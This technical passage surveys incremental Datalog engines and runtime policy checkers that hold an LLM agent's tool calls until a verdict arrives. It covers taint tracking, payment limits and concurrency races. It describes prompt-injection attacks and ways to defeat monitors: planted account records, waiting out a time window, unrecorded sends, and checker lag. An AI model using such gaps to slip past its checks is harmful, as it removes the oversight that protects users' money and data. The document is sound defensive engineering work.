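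DDlog exposes transactions instead of the frontier. The caller opens a transaction, inserts and deletes any number of base facts, and commits. The engine then applies them together and reports every change to the output relations. For v6, the checker would insert Edge(v5, v6) and ExternalSend(v6), commit, and look for Deny(v6) among the reported changes. If the checker refuses the email, it needs a second transaction to remove v6's facts. Only one transaction can be open at a time, so agents that share a checker have to take turns.

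Ryzhyk and Budiu tested DDlog on a firewall manager, whose central task is to find which nodes of a network can reach which others. On synthetic networks of about 55,000 to 100,000 nodes, DDlog ran several times faster than a hand-written, heavily optimized incremental Java program. DDlog keeps all its data in one machine's memory, so a checker would have to save the event graph separately and reload it after a crash.

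Compilation is inconvenient when a policy changes. According to *FlowLog*, even small DDlog programs often take more than 100 seconds to compile. An operator who added a prohibition halfway through a run would have to compile the new policy and load the record into it again. Stephenson built an interpreter to avoid this. It is a single differential dataflow program that takes the rules as input, so adding or removing a rule is an incremental update.

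The first version of the agent checker by Palumbo and colleagues compiled its policies through DDlog, but DDlog no longer appears to be under active development. Its repository now belongs to the vmware-archive account. Good First Issue's *vmware-archive/differential-datalog* dates the last change to July 7, 2023 and lists 140 open issues.

### FlowLog's design and batch results

FlowLog is a newer engine that is also built on differential dataflow. DDlog translates rules almost directly into dataflow operators, each of which keeps its own state, and this can take a lot of memory. FlowLog converts each rule into a query plan and improves the plan before generating operators. It merges neighbouring operators to avoid storing the results between them, and it computes parts shared by several rules only once. It also chooses the order of joins and filters out facts that cannot contribute to a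 complete match.

The order of joins matters more here than in an engine like Soufflé, which doesn't store partial matches. *FlowLog* reports tests on three programs with 91 different orderings of their rules' conditions. With the planner and the filter off, FlowLog ran out of time or memory on 25 of them, while Soufflé timed out on 23. With both on, FlowLog finished all 91. A policy author who lists conditions in a poor order is therefore less likely to make the checker run out of time or memory.

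The main benchmarks compared FlowLog with Soufflé, DDlog, the Datalog engine RecStep, and the databases DuckDB and Umbra. They covered 41 combinations of program and dataset, including graph searches, program analysis and medical ontologies. FlowLog was fastest on 21 combinations with four threads and on 36 with 64 threads. The table shows some of the times in seconds, with four threads before the slash and 64 after it.

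| Program and dataset | FlowLog | Soufflé | DDlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability, LiveJournal network | 11.3 / 5.1 | 21.5 / 19.1 | 112.3 / 104.1 |
| Andersen pointer analysis, large | 16.0 / 5.7 | 187.8 / 69.6 | 107.4 / 103.0 |
| Galen medical ontology | 32.2 / 8.7 | 59.3 / 36.8 | 111.6 / 64.6 |
| CSPA pointer analysis, httpd | 112.6 / 14.4 | 67.8 / 50.9 | 319.3 / 290.3 |
| Polonius borrow checker | 215.4 / 41.4 | 202.4 / 337.9 | 583.1 / 526.4 |
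| DDISASM disassembler, cvc5 | 87.5 / 12.6 | 27.3 / 14.5 | 438.6 / 111.3 |

Reachability from a single node is the same computation as spreading taint from one untrusted event. With four threads, FlowLog was about twice as fast as Soufflé on this computation and ten times as fast as DDlog. Much of FlowLog's advantage on other tasks comes from using many threads, and a checker with a small record would hardly have enough work for them.

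All of these runs evaluated a fixed set of facts from scratch, so their times don't apply to updates. In batch mode, FlowLog replaces the counts with a mark that a fact is present, which saves memory and arithmetic. Incremental mode uses ordinary counts because retracting a fact means subtracting from its count.

A later tool paper, also titled *FlowLog*, repeats the batch comparison on 24 program-analysis benchmarks with 32 threads. FlowLog was the fastest on all 24. On DOOP, an analysis that finds which objects each variable in a Java program may refer to, its median speedup was 3.9× over Soufflé and 22× over DDlog. On the Polonius borrow checker, the median speedups were 5.9× and 13×.

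### Time and memory for small updates

The same source program can also compile to an incremental version, where a user stages changes marked +1 or −1 and commits them together. The same tool paper measures one such update. The test loaded the Java server Tomcat, for which DOOP derived 4,986,481 facts about variables, and then deleted one base fact on which one derived fact depended. The update took about 7 milliseconds, while full recomputation took 2.23 seconds, roughly 320 times as long.

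Removing one conclusion takes very little computation, so most of the 7 milliseconds is probably fixed overhead from running the network of operators. The engine could derive about 15,700 facts from scratch in that time at the full run's average rate. This comparison is rough because a small evaluation also has overhead and DOOP derives other relations too. But the taint rules produce at most 1,000 facts in an agent run of 1,000 events, so incremental evaluation may have a smaller advantage on an agent's record.

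*Shared Arrangements* gives clearer evidence of a fixed overhead. With 32 workers, looking up one node in the graph took 0.64 milliseconds on average, and a batch of 1,000 lookups took 5.71 milliseconds. Each additional lookup took about 0.005 milliseconds, less than a hundredth of the time for the first. Checking an agent step is like the single lookup, because the run can't continue until the checker returns a verdict, so the checker can't batch a thousand steps.

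More threads can make small updates slower. When McSherry and colleagues updated shortest paths in a graph of a million nodes, extra threads helped with batches of 10,000 changes, but coordination between threads added time when only one record changed. With a single thread, Naiad took an average of 0.15 milliseconds to update shortest paths after a small change to a graph with 10 million edges, compared with 57.73 seconds for the initial computation. A checker for one agent run would probably do best with one thread.

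Some cases are slower than the averages suggest. *Shared Arrangements* also tested a program analysis that follows null values along assignments, much as the taint rule follows untrusted input along edges. The test removed 1,000 sources of null values, one at a time, on a single core.

| Program analysed | Full analysis | Removing one source, median | Removing one source, slowest |
|---|---|---|---|
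| Linux | 65.8 s | 1.05 ms | 7.34 ms |
| PostgreSQL | 32.0 s | 143 ms | 1,210 ms |
| httpd | 8.9 s | 18.1 ms | 201 ms |

Linux took longest to analyse in full, but its updates were the fastest. As with the other update methods, update time depends on how far the consequences of a changed fact reach.

Fast updates also take more memory. Naiad used 3,427 MB to find groups of mutually reachable nodes in a graph with two million edges, while an ordinary program in the same language used 514 MB. On four workloads in the 2025 paper, *FlowLog* used 3.5 times less memory than DDlog on average but still two to three times as much as Soufflé. In the later tests, it used about twice as much as Soufflé on DOOP and roughly the same amount on Polonius. An agent checker's memory use also depends on how many runs it has to hold at once, including those in which the agent is waiting for a person to reply.

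## Stream-based engines and limits on what they remember

Differential dataflow's two-part timestamps let an engine work on several input steps at once. *DBSP* (Budiu and Ryzhyk, 2022) gives up this ability for a simpler theory. It treats a changing database as a stream, a sequence with one value for each input step. Each value can be a whole relation or a set of changes to one. DBSP takes its operators and its name from digital signal processing.

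Facts carry signed integer weights, as in differential dataflow. To add two weighted sets, the engine adds the weights fact by fact, so the record after a step is the record before it plus the change. Two operators convert between changes and complete records:

```
integration:      I(s)[t] = s[0] + s[1] + ... + s[t]
differentiation:  D(s)[t] = s[t] − s[t−1]
```

Each operator undoes the other. If Q is a query that turns a record into conclusions, its incremental form is:

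```
QΔ = D ∘ Q ∘ I
```

Reading from right to left, the engine adds up all changes so far, runs Q on the result, and subtracts the previous conclusions. This is correct by definition but saves no work, because Q still runs on the whole record. The saving comes from the chain rule, which follows because I ∘ D changes nothing:

```
(Q1 ∘ Q2)Δ = D ∘ Q1 ∘ Q2 ∘ I
           = D ∘ Q1 ∘ (I ∘ D) ∘ Q2 ∘ I
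           = Q1Δ ∘ Q2Δ
```

A compiler can therefore make each operator incremental separately and then connect them. Filters and joins work on changes just as they do in differential dataflow, so a join has three terms. Two of them match the old facts of one relation with the new facts of the other, and the third matches the new facts of both.

Suppose a policy has an intermediate rule for external messages that untrusted input may have influenced:

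```
Risky(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a).
```

Before the email v6 arrives in the seven-event run, there are no external sends, and v3, v4 and v5 are tainted. The step for v6 adds both ExternalSend(v6) and Tainted(v6).

| Term | Facts compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| old ExternalSend ⋈ new Tainted | nothing with v6 | none |
| new ExternalSend ⋈ old Tainted | v6 with v3, v4 and v5 | none |
| new ExternalSend ⋈ new Tainted | v6 with v6 | +Risky(v6) |

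Only the last term finds the match, so an engine that left it out would release the email.

Budiu and Ryzhyk estimate the time for a join as the product of the sizes of the two changes. This estimate is too low when a small change matches many stored facts. If a supervisor who has approved 1,000 payments loses that role, one retraction removes 1,000 Approved facts.

### Recursion and strict order

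For recursive rules, DBSP gives each input step an inner stream with one value per round. One operator feeds the base facts into the first round, a delay passes each round's result to the next, and another operator adds up the changes from all rounds. In naive evaluation, the loop body sits between an integration operator (I) and a differentiation operator (D), so it already has the incremental form. Applying the chain rule and a similar rule for loops turns it into semi-naive evaluation.

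The compiler applies the same transformation a second time, across input steps, so that the engine can update its conclusions when the input changes. The engine then works with changes to changes, such as "v4 no longer becomes tainted in round 2". Applying the join formula twice would give nine terms, which Budiu and Ryzhyk reduce to four.

Inside a loop, DBSP uses the same pairs of step and round as differential dataflow, but it processes input steps strictly one after another. Differential dataflow is more general because it also allows updates to past values in a stream. If a scanner labels v3 as untrusted at step 9, a DBSP checker records the label as a change at step 9 and leaves earlier results unchanged. This suits an audit because the stream shows the information the checker had at each verdict.

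Strict order also helps when two agents share a limit. If only one more payment is allowed and both agents request one, the checker will refuse the second request as long as it records the first payment as released before evaluating the second. But agents with nothing in common also have to wait for each other, unless each has its own checker.

### When an update may stop

The engine must detect when a loop has finished. Budiu and Ryzhyk suggest that for Datalog it can stop at the first round that changes nothing. This is correct for a single evaluation, but *Fixing the Fixpoint* (Yang, Chajed and Reps, 2026) shows that it can give wrong answers for updates. In the paper's example, a query computes which nodes in a graph can reach which others. The graph starts with the edges 1→2→3→4, and an update replaces all three with 1→5→3 and 2→6→4.

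| Shortest distance | Pairs before | Pairs after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1,2), (2,3), (3,4) | (1,5), (5,3), (2,6), (6,4) | three removed, four added |
| 2 | (1,3), (2,4) | (1,3), (2,4) | none |
| 3 | (1,4) | none | (1,4) removed |

An engine that stops at distance 2 keeps the pair (1,4), although node 1 can no longer reach node 4. If an edge meant that one agent may use another's permissions, agent 1 would keep agent 4's permissions after losing the last route to them.

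The same problem occurs in the seven-event run, even though nothing is retracted. When v6 arrives, no taint changes in rounds 1 to 3, and Tainted(v6) appears only in round 4. An engine that stops at the first round without a taint change would finish after round 1, miss the taint and release the email.

The commercial engine Feldera, which its *Publications* page describes as based on DBSP, uses a safer test for ending a loop. Each operator has a check for whether its output would stay the same if its input did, and the loop ends only when every check passes. Yang and colleagues prove that a test of this kind never stops too early, and that it always detects the end for Datalog queries and their incremental versions. They checked the proofs in Lean. They also prove that no exact test exists for every possible DBSP program, because such a test would solve the halting problem. Feldera's compiler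 rejects recursion nested inside recursion, but stratified rules don't need it, since each level runs its own loop.

The number of rounds also affects speed. According to Budiu and Ryzhyk, an update may in the worst case go through as many rounds as a full evaluation. In the chain of 1,000 events whose first event is untrusted, the last event becomes tainted in round 1,000, so an engine that steps through every round goes through 999 rounds in which no taint changes. If every event depends directly on all earlier ones, the last event becomes tainted in round 2.

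There is less evidence about actual times. The 2022 paper describes a prototype without measuring it, and Yang and colleagues leave a comparison with full recomputation to future work. In *Universal IVM*, a post on Feldera's website, co-founder Ryzhyk (2025) shows a delay of 100 milliseconds in a diagram of streaming SQL queries and promises less than a second for updates to large stored datasets. These are a vendor's figures for whole data pipelines, so they are a poor guide to how long one small rule update takes. The measured times for differential dataflow are probably a better guide, because DBSP's operators derive from it.

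### How much a rule requires the checker to store

*Stream programs are monoid homomorphisms with state* (2025) notes that a DBSP program must hold all its state in explicit delay and feedback operators, which makes it fairly easy to see what uses memory. Filters store nothing. A join stores both of its input relations, because a later fact on one side may match any earlier fact on the other. The operator that removes duplicates also stores its whole input. For a recursive rule, the engine also stores the round each change belongs to.

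Many rules need much less than this. For example, a policy may forbid external email once any secret has entered the run. A checker written for this one rule could store a single bit, whereas a general engine would store every Secret fact. The next table shows what such checkers would store for several rules.

| Question the rule asks | What the checker stores | Amount after 1,000 events |
|---|---|---|
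| Has any secret entered the run? | one yes-or-no value | 1 bit |
| Is this event tainted, if labels never change? | one label per event | 1,000 bits |
| Is this event tainted, if labels can change later? | labels and edges | up to 499,500 edges |
| Which earlier events influenced this one? | all dependent pairs | up to 499,500 pairs |
| Has this payee appeared in the account records? | each distinct payee | one entry per payee |

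When labels never change, the checker can discard an event's incoming edges once it has computed the event's label. If a reviewer can clear an old file, the checker must keep the edges to find what the file affected. Similarly, if somebody can declassify a secret, the checker for the one-bit rule must store at least the list of current secrets to know whether any others remain.

In a run where every event depends on all earlier ones, even the taint rule needs only one bit, because the first untrusted input taints everything after it. Separate labels are useful only when some events do not depend on every earlier one, for example when several agents work in parallel.

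These amounts are small for a single run. At one bit per pair, 499,500 pairs take about 62 kilobytes. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of events. A personal assistant that accumulated 100,000 events over several months could have five billion pairs, which would take about 625 megabytes even at one bit each.

### Payments within ten minutes

A rule about recent events can let the checker forget old ones. Suppose an agent may make at most two payments in any ten minutes:

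```
Recent(p) :- Payment(p, t), Now(n), n - t < 10.
Count(c)  :- c = count : { Recent(p) }.
Deny(a)   :- PaymentCall(a), Count(c), c >= 2.
```

Payment(p, t) records that the checker released payment p at minute t, and Now(n) is the current minute.

| Minute | What happens | Change to Recent | Recent payments afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | the agent requests p1, and the checker releases it | +p1 | 1 |
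| 4 | the agent requests p2, and the checker releases it | +p2 | 2 |
| 9 | the agent requests p3, and the checker refuses | none | 2 |
| 10 | p1 becomes ten minutes old | −p1 | 1 |
| 11 | the agent requests p4, and the checker releases it | +p4 | 2 |
| 14 | p2 becomes ten minutes old | −p2 | 1 |

At minute 10 the agent does nothing, but Recent(p1) stops being true. Expiry therefore retracts a fact, and the checker has to update every conclusion that depends on it. Here the checker replaces Count(2) with Count(1). If the rule were recursive, it would need one of the methods for withdrawing conclusions.

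Only released payments count towards the limit. If refused requests counted too, an agent that retried every few minutes would keep the window full and could never pay again.

The checker doesn't have to update its conclusions every minute, as long as it removes expired facts before each verdict. If it skipped that step here, it would only refuse payments that the policy allows. But if an approval lasted ten minutes, the checker would release a payment after the approval had expired.

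Budiu and Ryzhyk show how to write such a window so that memory stays bounded. A direct translation keeps every payment since the start and then selects the recent ones, so the stored collection grows forever. If the engine instead drops old payments from the collection at every step, it gets the same result without using memory for them. This relies on the clock never going backwards. If somebody set it back, a payment the engine had already dropped could belong in the window again, and the agent could exceed its limit.

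A window limits memory only to the extent that it limits the number of events inside it. For the rule above, the checker needs to store only the times of the last two released payments, since it never allows more than two in a window. A limit of $500 in ten minutes could allow hundreds of small payments, and the checker would have to store each one to know how much to subtract when it leaves the window.

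Windows are unsuitable for tracking taint. If Untrusted(v3) expired after ten minutes, an attacker could plant text in the vendor's file telling the agent to wait eleven minutes before sending the secret. Deleting old events from the graph could also make the checker miss taint, because a path from v3 to v6 may run through events it has already dropped.

### A temporal-logic monitor

Some policy languages are designed for rules about order and time. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested one of them, metric first-order temporal logic, in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*. Its formulas can refer to earlier events, compare the data in them and limit how long ago they happened. For example, one rule flags any transfer to a payee that has not appeared before as a known payee.

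The researchers used MonPoly, an existing monitor for this logic, on agent runs that others had recorded, so no agent ran during the tests. They took 6,680 attacked and 123 harmless runs of GPT-4o from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in emails, files and other data that an agent reads. STAC contains 483 attacks in which a chain of harmless-looking calls leads to a harmful one.

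Five general rules each required an earlier approval for one type of risky action, such as deleting data, moving money or sending information out. The rules flagged 70.1% of the successful AgentDojo attacks and 71.8% of the STAC attacks, but also 29.3% of the harmless runs. None of the AgentDojo runs contained an approval, so on that benchmark the rules flagged every risky type of tool, which a list of tool names would also have done.

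The rule about known payees relies on the history. On the banking tasks, a rule that flagged every unapproved transfer caught 79.2% of successful attacks and flagged 44% of harmless runs. Flagging only transfers to unknown payees reduced these figures to 70% and 24%. This model had only 25 harmless banking runs, but false alarms also fell for 20 of the 22 models compared and rose for none.

An attacker can defeat the simple version of this rule by planting a line that looks like an account record. This made the attacker's account appear known in 94% of the 403 banking attacks that the rule had caught. A stricter version accepted a payee as known only if it came from the answer to a lookup that the agent actually made. The planted line no longer worked, and the rule still caught the same attacks. The stricter version would fail if an attacker could forge the lookup or control the tool that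 answers it. A Datalog checker has the same weakness if it accepts base facts from text that an attacker can write.

None of the benchmarks records times, so time limits were tested only on logs written for the purpose. One rule allows at most two uses of a device within six hours. MonPoly flagged the third of three uses at hours 0, 2 and 5, but none of those at hours 30, 33 and 40. Another rule requires consent within the 24 hours before an export. MonPoly allowed an export 12 hours after consent and flagged one after 48 hours. These tests show that the monitor handles time correctly, but not how well such rules catch real attacks.

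The formula determines what a monitor has to store. A monitor must keep every known payee to check the payee rule, but only the latest consent for each object to check the consent rule. MonPoly used 8 to 14 megabytes of memory in all the reported speed tests. It processed 52,000 to 179,000 events per second on the STAC log and about 800,000 on a log from AgentDojo, or roughly 1 to 19 microseconds per event. The STAC log has only 357 time points, so MonPoly spent much of the run time on that log starting up. These speeds are averages over whole logs. A live checker that handles one call at a time would also need time to pass each call to the monitor and wait for its answer.

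### Sapien's regular expressions

Fixed rules can't easily tell whether a payment is what the user asked for. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, describe a system from Google in which a language model writes a new policy for every task. It does so from the user's request and the tools' documentation, before the agent has read anything that an attacker could have planted. The policy is a regular expression over tool calls. For "Pay my Acme invoice", a simplified version is:

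```
list_invoices@inv . pay(vendor="Acme", amount=PREDICATE(on_invoice))
```

The dot means "then", and @inv stores the result of the first call. The predicate on_invoice is a short Python function that compares the amount with the stored invoice. The agent can't pay another vendor, invent an amount or pay before it has read the invoices. Policies can also let the steps of several subtasks alternate, use a language model to answer a narrow yes-or-no question, or leave a part open until the agent has read a document the user named, such as a to-do list.

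During the run, Sapien stores how far the agent has got in the expression and the results that later conditions may need. Sometimes it has to store several interpretations of the run. Suppose the agent must forward an invoice from Acme and answer a question from Bob, and each subtask starts with a search of the inbox. The first search could belong to either subtask, so Sapien stores both interpretations. After two searches there are still two, with the results assigned in opposite ways. Forwarding the Acme invoice rules out one of them. With five such subtasks, five searches would leave 120 interpretations. Repeated steps can also use a lot of memory, since Sapien may store every email the agent reads under a policy that lets it read any number of them.

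Sapien handles refused calls more simply than an incremental Datalog engine. It tests a candidate action without changing its state and moves forward only after the tool returns a result, so a refusal leaves nothing to retract. When the prototype fills in an open part of a policy, it does a form of full re-evaluation, rebuilding the whole expression and replaying all recorded calls.

The researchers tested Sapien with four models on AgentDojo's 97 tasks and on Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 longer tasks. They assumed that the model writing the original policy worked faithfully but that an attacker fully controlled the agent, and asked whether the policy allowed any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. On AgentDojo, Sapien blocked 93–95% of 949 attacks, compared with 83–87% for a list of allowed tools chosen for each task. On Toolathlon, where the attacks used tools that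 the task itself needed, Sapien blocked 64.6% of 212 attacks and the list blocked 32.4%, both with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Most of the remaining attacks depended on the meaning of a text, such as a false statement in a report the agent was supposed to write.

Sapien completed one to five fewer AgentDojo tasks than an agent without a policy, depending on the model. Its checks were fast, but writing the policies was slow.

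| Part of the process | Time |
|---|---|
| Rule check on one call, without a language model | under 1 ms |
| Interception and logging of one call on Toolathlon | about 15–45 ms |
| Yes-or-no questions to a language model, per AgentDojo task | 1.4–3.5 s |
| New attempt by the agent after a refusal | 4.4–10.7 s |
| Writing the policy, per AgentDojo task | 43–100 s |
| Writing the policy, per Toolathlon task, with Gemini 3.8 Flash | 148 s |
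| Filling in an open part of a policy | 74–196 s |

Toolathlon tasks run with Gemini 3.8 Flash took an average of 679 seconds with Sapien and 548 seconds without a policy. Checking rules faster would hardly change this. A team that writes its Datalog policy once by hand spends no time writing policies during the run, but its rules can't adapt to each request.

### Rules about paths through the event graph

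Neither the temporal formulas nor Sapien's expressions can directly define a relation such as Tainted or Depends, which passes a fact along any number of edges. A temporal formula can follow only a fixed number of edges, like a Datalog policy without recursion. Sapien can repeat a step any number of times, but the repetition follows the order of the calls, and its call records don't show which event influenced which. Tiffany and colleagues note that FORGE can express such conditions and that Sapien could be extended to include them.

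For a single agent that reads its whole history before every call, checking the order of events is often enough. A temporal rule can block an external email after the run has included both untrusted input and a secret, and it would give the same verdict on v6 as the Datalog rules.

When agents work in parallel, either kind of rule, temporal or Datalog, may allow an action that the other refuses. Suppose one agent reads the vendor's file while another, which has no contact with the first, reads a secret and emails it to an outside auditor. The temporal rule refuses the email, but the Datalog rules allow it because no path connects the email to the vendor's file. A more dangerous disagreement can arise under the policy that requires a security scan before code is published. If one agent edits its copy of the code and another then scans a different copy, a temporal rule that only requires a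 passing scan after the last edit would let the first agent publish unscanned code. The Datalog rule refuses because the scan doesn't depend on the edit. To give the same verdict, the temporal rule would need each event to identify the copy it concerns, or a separate component that follows the edges and labels the edits a scan has covered.

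## Holding an action until the verdict is ready

A verdict is useful only if the action can't run before it arrives. FORGE ensures this by wrapping the function through which an agent framework runs its tools. Palumbo and colleagues did this for several frameworks, including LangChain and Google's ADK. They also wrapped two common Python libraries for web requests, because code inside a tool can contact a server without going through the framework. For the email v6, the steps are:

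1. The model requests an email, and the framework calls the wrapped function. The wrapper holds the request, so the mail tool doesn't start.
2. The wrapper sends the checker the tool's name and arguments, the message that led to the call, and a credential for the agent, such as a certificate or an API key.
3. The checker verifies the credential and evaluates the rules. It rejects any request whose credential it can't verify.
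4. After a refusal, the wrapper returns an explanation to the agent as a message. Otherwise it calls the original function and records the result as a new event.

The wrapper has to pass on exactly what the checker examined. If the mail tool read its recipients from a file, somebody could change the file after the verdict but before the tool sent the mail.

Some designs rely on the developer to enforce the verdict. PyPI's *sasy* describes a Python client for a similar checker. A program that uses the client directly requests a decision, then performs the action itself if the decision is positive. If the developer omits that condition for one tool, nothing blocks that tool's calls.

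### Inserting the action or asking about it

An incremental checker can test v6 in two ways. With provisional insertion, it adds v6's base facts to the record, checks whether Deny(v6) is derived, and undoes the insertion if it refuses the email. With a read-only query, it leaves the record unchanged and looks up the labels of the events v6 would depend on. The only such event is v5, which is tainted and carries a secret, so an external send at this point would break the rule.

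The table compares the work for the last event in the 1,000-event model, where every event depends on all earlier ones and the first is untrusted. It counts only the work for the recursive taint rule.

| Method | Before the verdict | After a refusal | After a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-naive, with the candidate in a separate set | 999 firings | delete the set | merge the set |
| Counting | 999 firings | 999 decrements | nothing |
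| Delete-and-rederive | 999 firings | 999 firings and one test | nothing |
| Differential dataflow | 999 firings | 999 subtractions | nothing |
| Read-only question | 1 lookup, or 999 if no event is tainted | nothing | 999 firings |

With the read-only question, the checker does the least work while the agent waits. If it releases the action, it must still do the 999 firings, but it can do them while the tool runs. The work of undoing an insertion matters less because refusals are fairly rare. Palumbo and colleagues counted 246 refused calls in 1,968 customer-service runs under FORGE, an average of one in every eight runs.

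Another way to undo an insertion is to save the whole state beforehand and restore it. The documentation of Logtalk, an extension of Prolog, describes a Datalog engine in which "begin" saves a snapshot of the state and "commit" discards it. SWI-Prolog lists the same commands, along with "rollback", for a library that updates its conclusions by counting their support. A snapshot makes it simple to refuse an action, but if the engine copies every fact, each check in the 1,000-event model starts by copying about half a million edges.

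Docs.rs' *biscuit-auth 6.0.0* shows a related technique in the source code of Biscuit, an authorization token system with a Datalog evaluator. A comment in the code suggests loading a large set of facts once, then cloning the evaluator for each check. The program can discard the clone after the check, so there is nothing to undo. However, if the evaluator hasn't run before it is cloned, each clone has to derive its conclusions from scratch.

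Provisional insertion is risky when several agents share a checker. Suppose one agent asks to cancel an earlier $40 payment, and the checker inserts the cancellation to test it, which lowers the spending total by $40. If the checker tests another agent's payment at that moment, the payment may pass only because the total is lower, and the checker may then refuse the cancellation. The checker therefore has to hide provisional facts from every other check.

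A read-only question needs rules that work for an action that isn't in the record. The taint rule needs one form for recorded events and another for candidates, and a limit on payments has to add the candidate's amount explicitly. An author who changes one form but forgets the other creates a gap in the checks. The engine must also allow such lookups. With DDlog, a checker could copy the reported changes to Tainted and HasSecret into its own table and apply the Deny rule there.

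### When the checker lags behind the run

Both methods assume that the checker has a record of everything that came before the action. If the checker is a separate process, the record of v5 may still be on its way when the request for v6 arrives. The checker then has no labels for v5. Because Datalog treats a missing fact as false, the checker raises no error, fails to derive Deny(v6), and releases the email.

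Lag is less dangerous for approvals. If a supervisor's approval arrives late, the checker blocks a payment it should have allowed, and the agent can try again.

FORGE prevents both errors by numbering the updates to the event graph. Its policy engine is a pool of workers, each with its own copy of the graph in memory. A separate service records events and streams the numbered updates to all the workers, and each worker tracks the number of the latest update it has applied. Every request for a verdict includes an update number by which the action's whole history had been recorded. A worker that hasn't reached that number waits until it does before giving its verdict.

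If each event in the example is one update, v0 has number 1 and v5 has number 6. The request for v6 therefore carries the number 6.

| Worker's latest update | Latest event in its copy | What the worker does |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | v3 | waits for updates 5 and 6 |
| 5 | v4 | waits for update 6 |
| 6 | v5 | evaluates the rules and refuses the email |
| 9 | three later events by another agent | evaluates the rules and refuses the email |

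The number is a minimum, so two workers may evaluate the same request on different records. This doesn't matter for rules about the action's own history, which both records contain in full. It can matter for a rule about something outside that history, such as a supervisor revoking an agent's right to send email. A worker at update 6 could miss a revocation numbered 8. The checker could instead require the latest number when the request arrives, but the agent would then also have to wait for updates about unrelated events. Differential dataflow's frontier solves a related problem by showing when the conclusions from submitted facts are complete.

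The numbering relies on FORGE registering all the events a wrapped function produces before any other part of the system can use them. This normally holds because the wrapper finishes registering them before the function returns.

Palumbo and colleagues describe a case in which the condition can fail. A wrapped function may start several concurrent tasks that send messages themselves. If FORGE hasn't wrapped the lower-level function that sends these messages, another agent can receive one before it is recorded. For example, a research tool might start two downloads and pass the text of the first to a writing agent while the second is still running. If the writing agent now asks to send an email, its recorded history lacks the untrusted text. The request carries too low a number, so the worker may release the email without waiting. Wrapping the lower-level function would close the gap, but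 somebody has to notice the gap first.

A checker that gets its events from a log has the same problem. SASY Labs' *Enforce Policy on Claude Code* describes a plugin for Anthropic's coding agent in which a background process reconstructs the event graph from the session transcript. Such a process has to make sure it has read the transcript up to the current call before it gives a verdict.

### Two refunds at the same time

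Even a fully up-to-date checker can make a mistake when actions run in parallel. Consider a support agent that may refund a customer at most $100 in total:

```
Refunded(t) :- t = sum n : { Refund(r, n) }.
Deny(a)     :- RefundCall(a, n), Refunded(t), t + n > 100.
```

The agent requests two refunds of $60 in the same message. Neither has run yet, so the total is zero at both checks. Each refund is within the limit, so the checker releases both and the customer receives $120. FORGE's numbering doesn't prevent this, because neither refund is in the other's history.

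Agents often make several requests at once. In the runs under FORGE, 34.0% of airline turns with tool calls contained more than one call, as did 20.4% of retail turns. The instructions for both tasks required agents to make one call at a time, but the Datalog policies didn't enforce this. The same problem affects rules that don't involve amounts. FORGE's retail policy locks an order once an authorized change, such as a replacement of its items, has succeeded. If the checker gave verdicts on two changes before either had run, it would find the order unlocked both times. In eight retail runs without FORGE, the agent replaced an order's items and changed its address in one batch of calls.

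Serial checking is the simplest solution. The checker holds the second refund until the result of the first is in the record. The total is then $60, so the checker refuses the second refund. If the payment service had rejected the first, the total would still be zero and the second could go ahead. But the second refund has to wait for the payment service as well as for the first verdict. If the service takes three seconds per refund, the last of five permitted refunds waits twelve seconds to start.

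Reservation avoids most of this delay. When the checker releases a refund, it immediately counts the amount as spent:

```
Committed(t) :- t = sum n : { Held(r, n) }.
Deny(a)      :- RefundCall(a, n), Committed(t), t + n > 100.
```

The checker adds the reservation Held(r1, 60) as it releases the first refund, before it evaluates the second. It can then refuse the second refund while the first is still running. If the payment service confirms that the first refund failed, the checker retracts the reservation. If the service never responds, the checker should keep the reservation because the money may have left the account. It also has to save reservations to durable storage, or a crash would erase them.

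The evaluation and the reservation must be a single step that no other check can interrupt. Otherwise, two workers with separate copies of the record could both read a total of zero. An operator could send all of a customer's refunds to the same worker and still run different customers' refunds in parallel.

The checker can also evaluate both refunds as one batch. It inserts them together, finds a total of $120 and refuses the batch, even though one of the refunds would have been acceptable. It could explain the refusal so that the agent can choose one refund and ask again. It could also search for a subset that passes, but a batch of ten calls has 1,023 non-empty subsets. *Provenance guided rollback suggestions* studies the similar problem of finding which changes to undo when an update to a Datalog program's input has unwanted results.

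A batch can also pass when one of its steps would fail if checked alone. If the agent has already refunded $80, a new refund of $60 and a reversal of an earlier $50 refund together bring the total to $90. But if the refund runs before the reversal, the total first reaches $140. The checker would have to set the order of the calls or test the limit for every possible order.

| Approach | When the second refund gets its verdict | If the first refund later fails |
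|---|---|---|
| Serial checking | after the first has finished | the second can still go ahead |
| Reservation | right after the first verdict | the agent has to request the second again |
| One batch | together with the first | the agent has to request the second again |

Reservation is probably the best choice for amounts because it works even when two agents make their requests independently, while a batch check works only if all the calls arrive together. For actions that change the same object, such as an order, serial checking is safer because the second verdict may depend on what the first action did.

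### Work before the request arrives

While the model writes its next message, which usually takes seconds, an incremental checker can process the events that have already arrived. It can also compute the unfinished message's labels, because the events in the model's input are fixed as soon as the model starts writing. After v5 arrives in the example, the checker can establish that the next message will be tainted and carry a secret. Under the example's policy, it can then decide to refuse any external send before the message is finished, whatever the email contains.

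A checker can also collect facts from outside the run. SASY Labs' *Claude Code has your shell. What's watching it?* describes a checker that scans edited files for passwords and known vulnerabilities and caches the results. When the agent asks to publish its code, the checker can use a cached result that already covers the latest edits. A cached fact can become stale, though, for example if a private repository becomes public after the checker has looked up its status.

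Other work has to wait for the call's arguments. A rule about the recipient of an email needs the address, and a limit on refunds needs the amount. The rules that Palumbo and colleagues tested on AgentDojo trace where an action's target came from, which can't be done until the agent has named the target. Some of their rules for a personal assistant also use a language model to check whether a reply reveals private reasons for being busy. This check can't start until the reply is finished, and the model call adds to the delay.

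Tool calls usually arrive with the tool's name first. The checker can use the name to select the relevant rules while the arguments are still coming in. It shouldn't release anything based on incomplete arguments, because an amount that begins with 50 may turn out to be 500.

A verdict the checker prepared in advance is valid only while the facts behind it hold. If a supervisor revokes an approval while the model is writing, the checker has to discard any permission that relied on that approval. The checker should therefore compare the record's current update number with the one it used for the verdict, and evaluate the affected rules again if the numbers differ.

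### Timeouts and limits on evaluation

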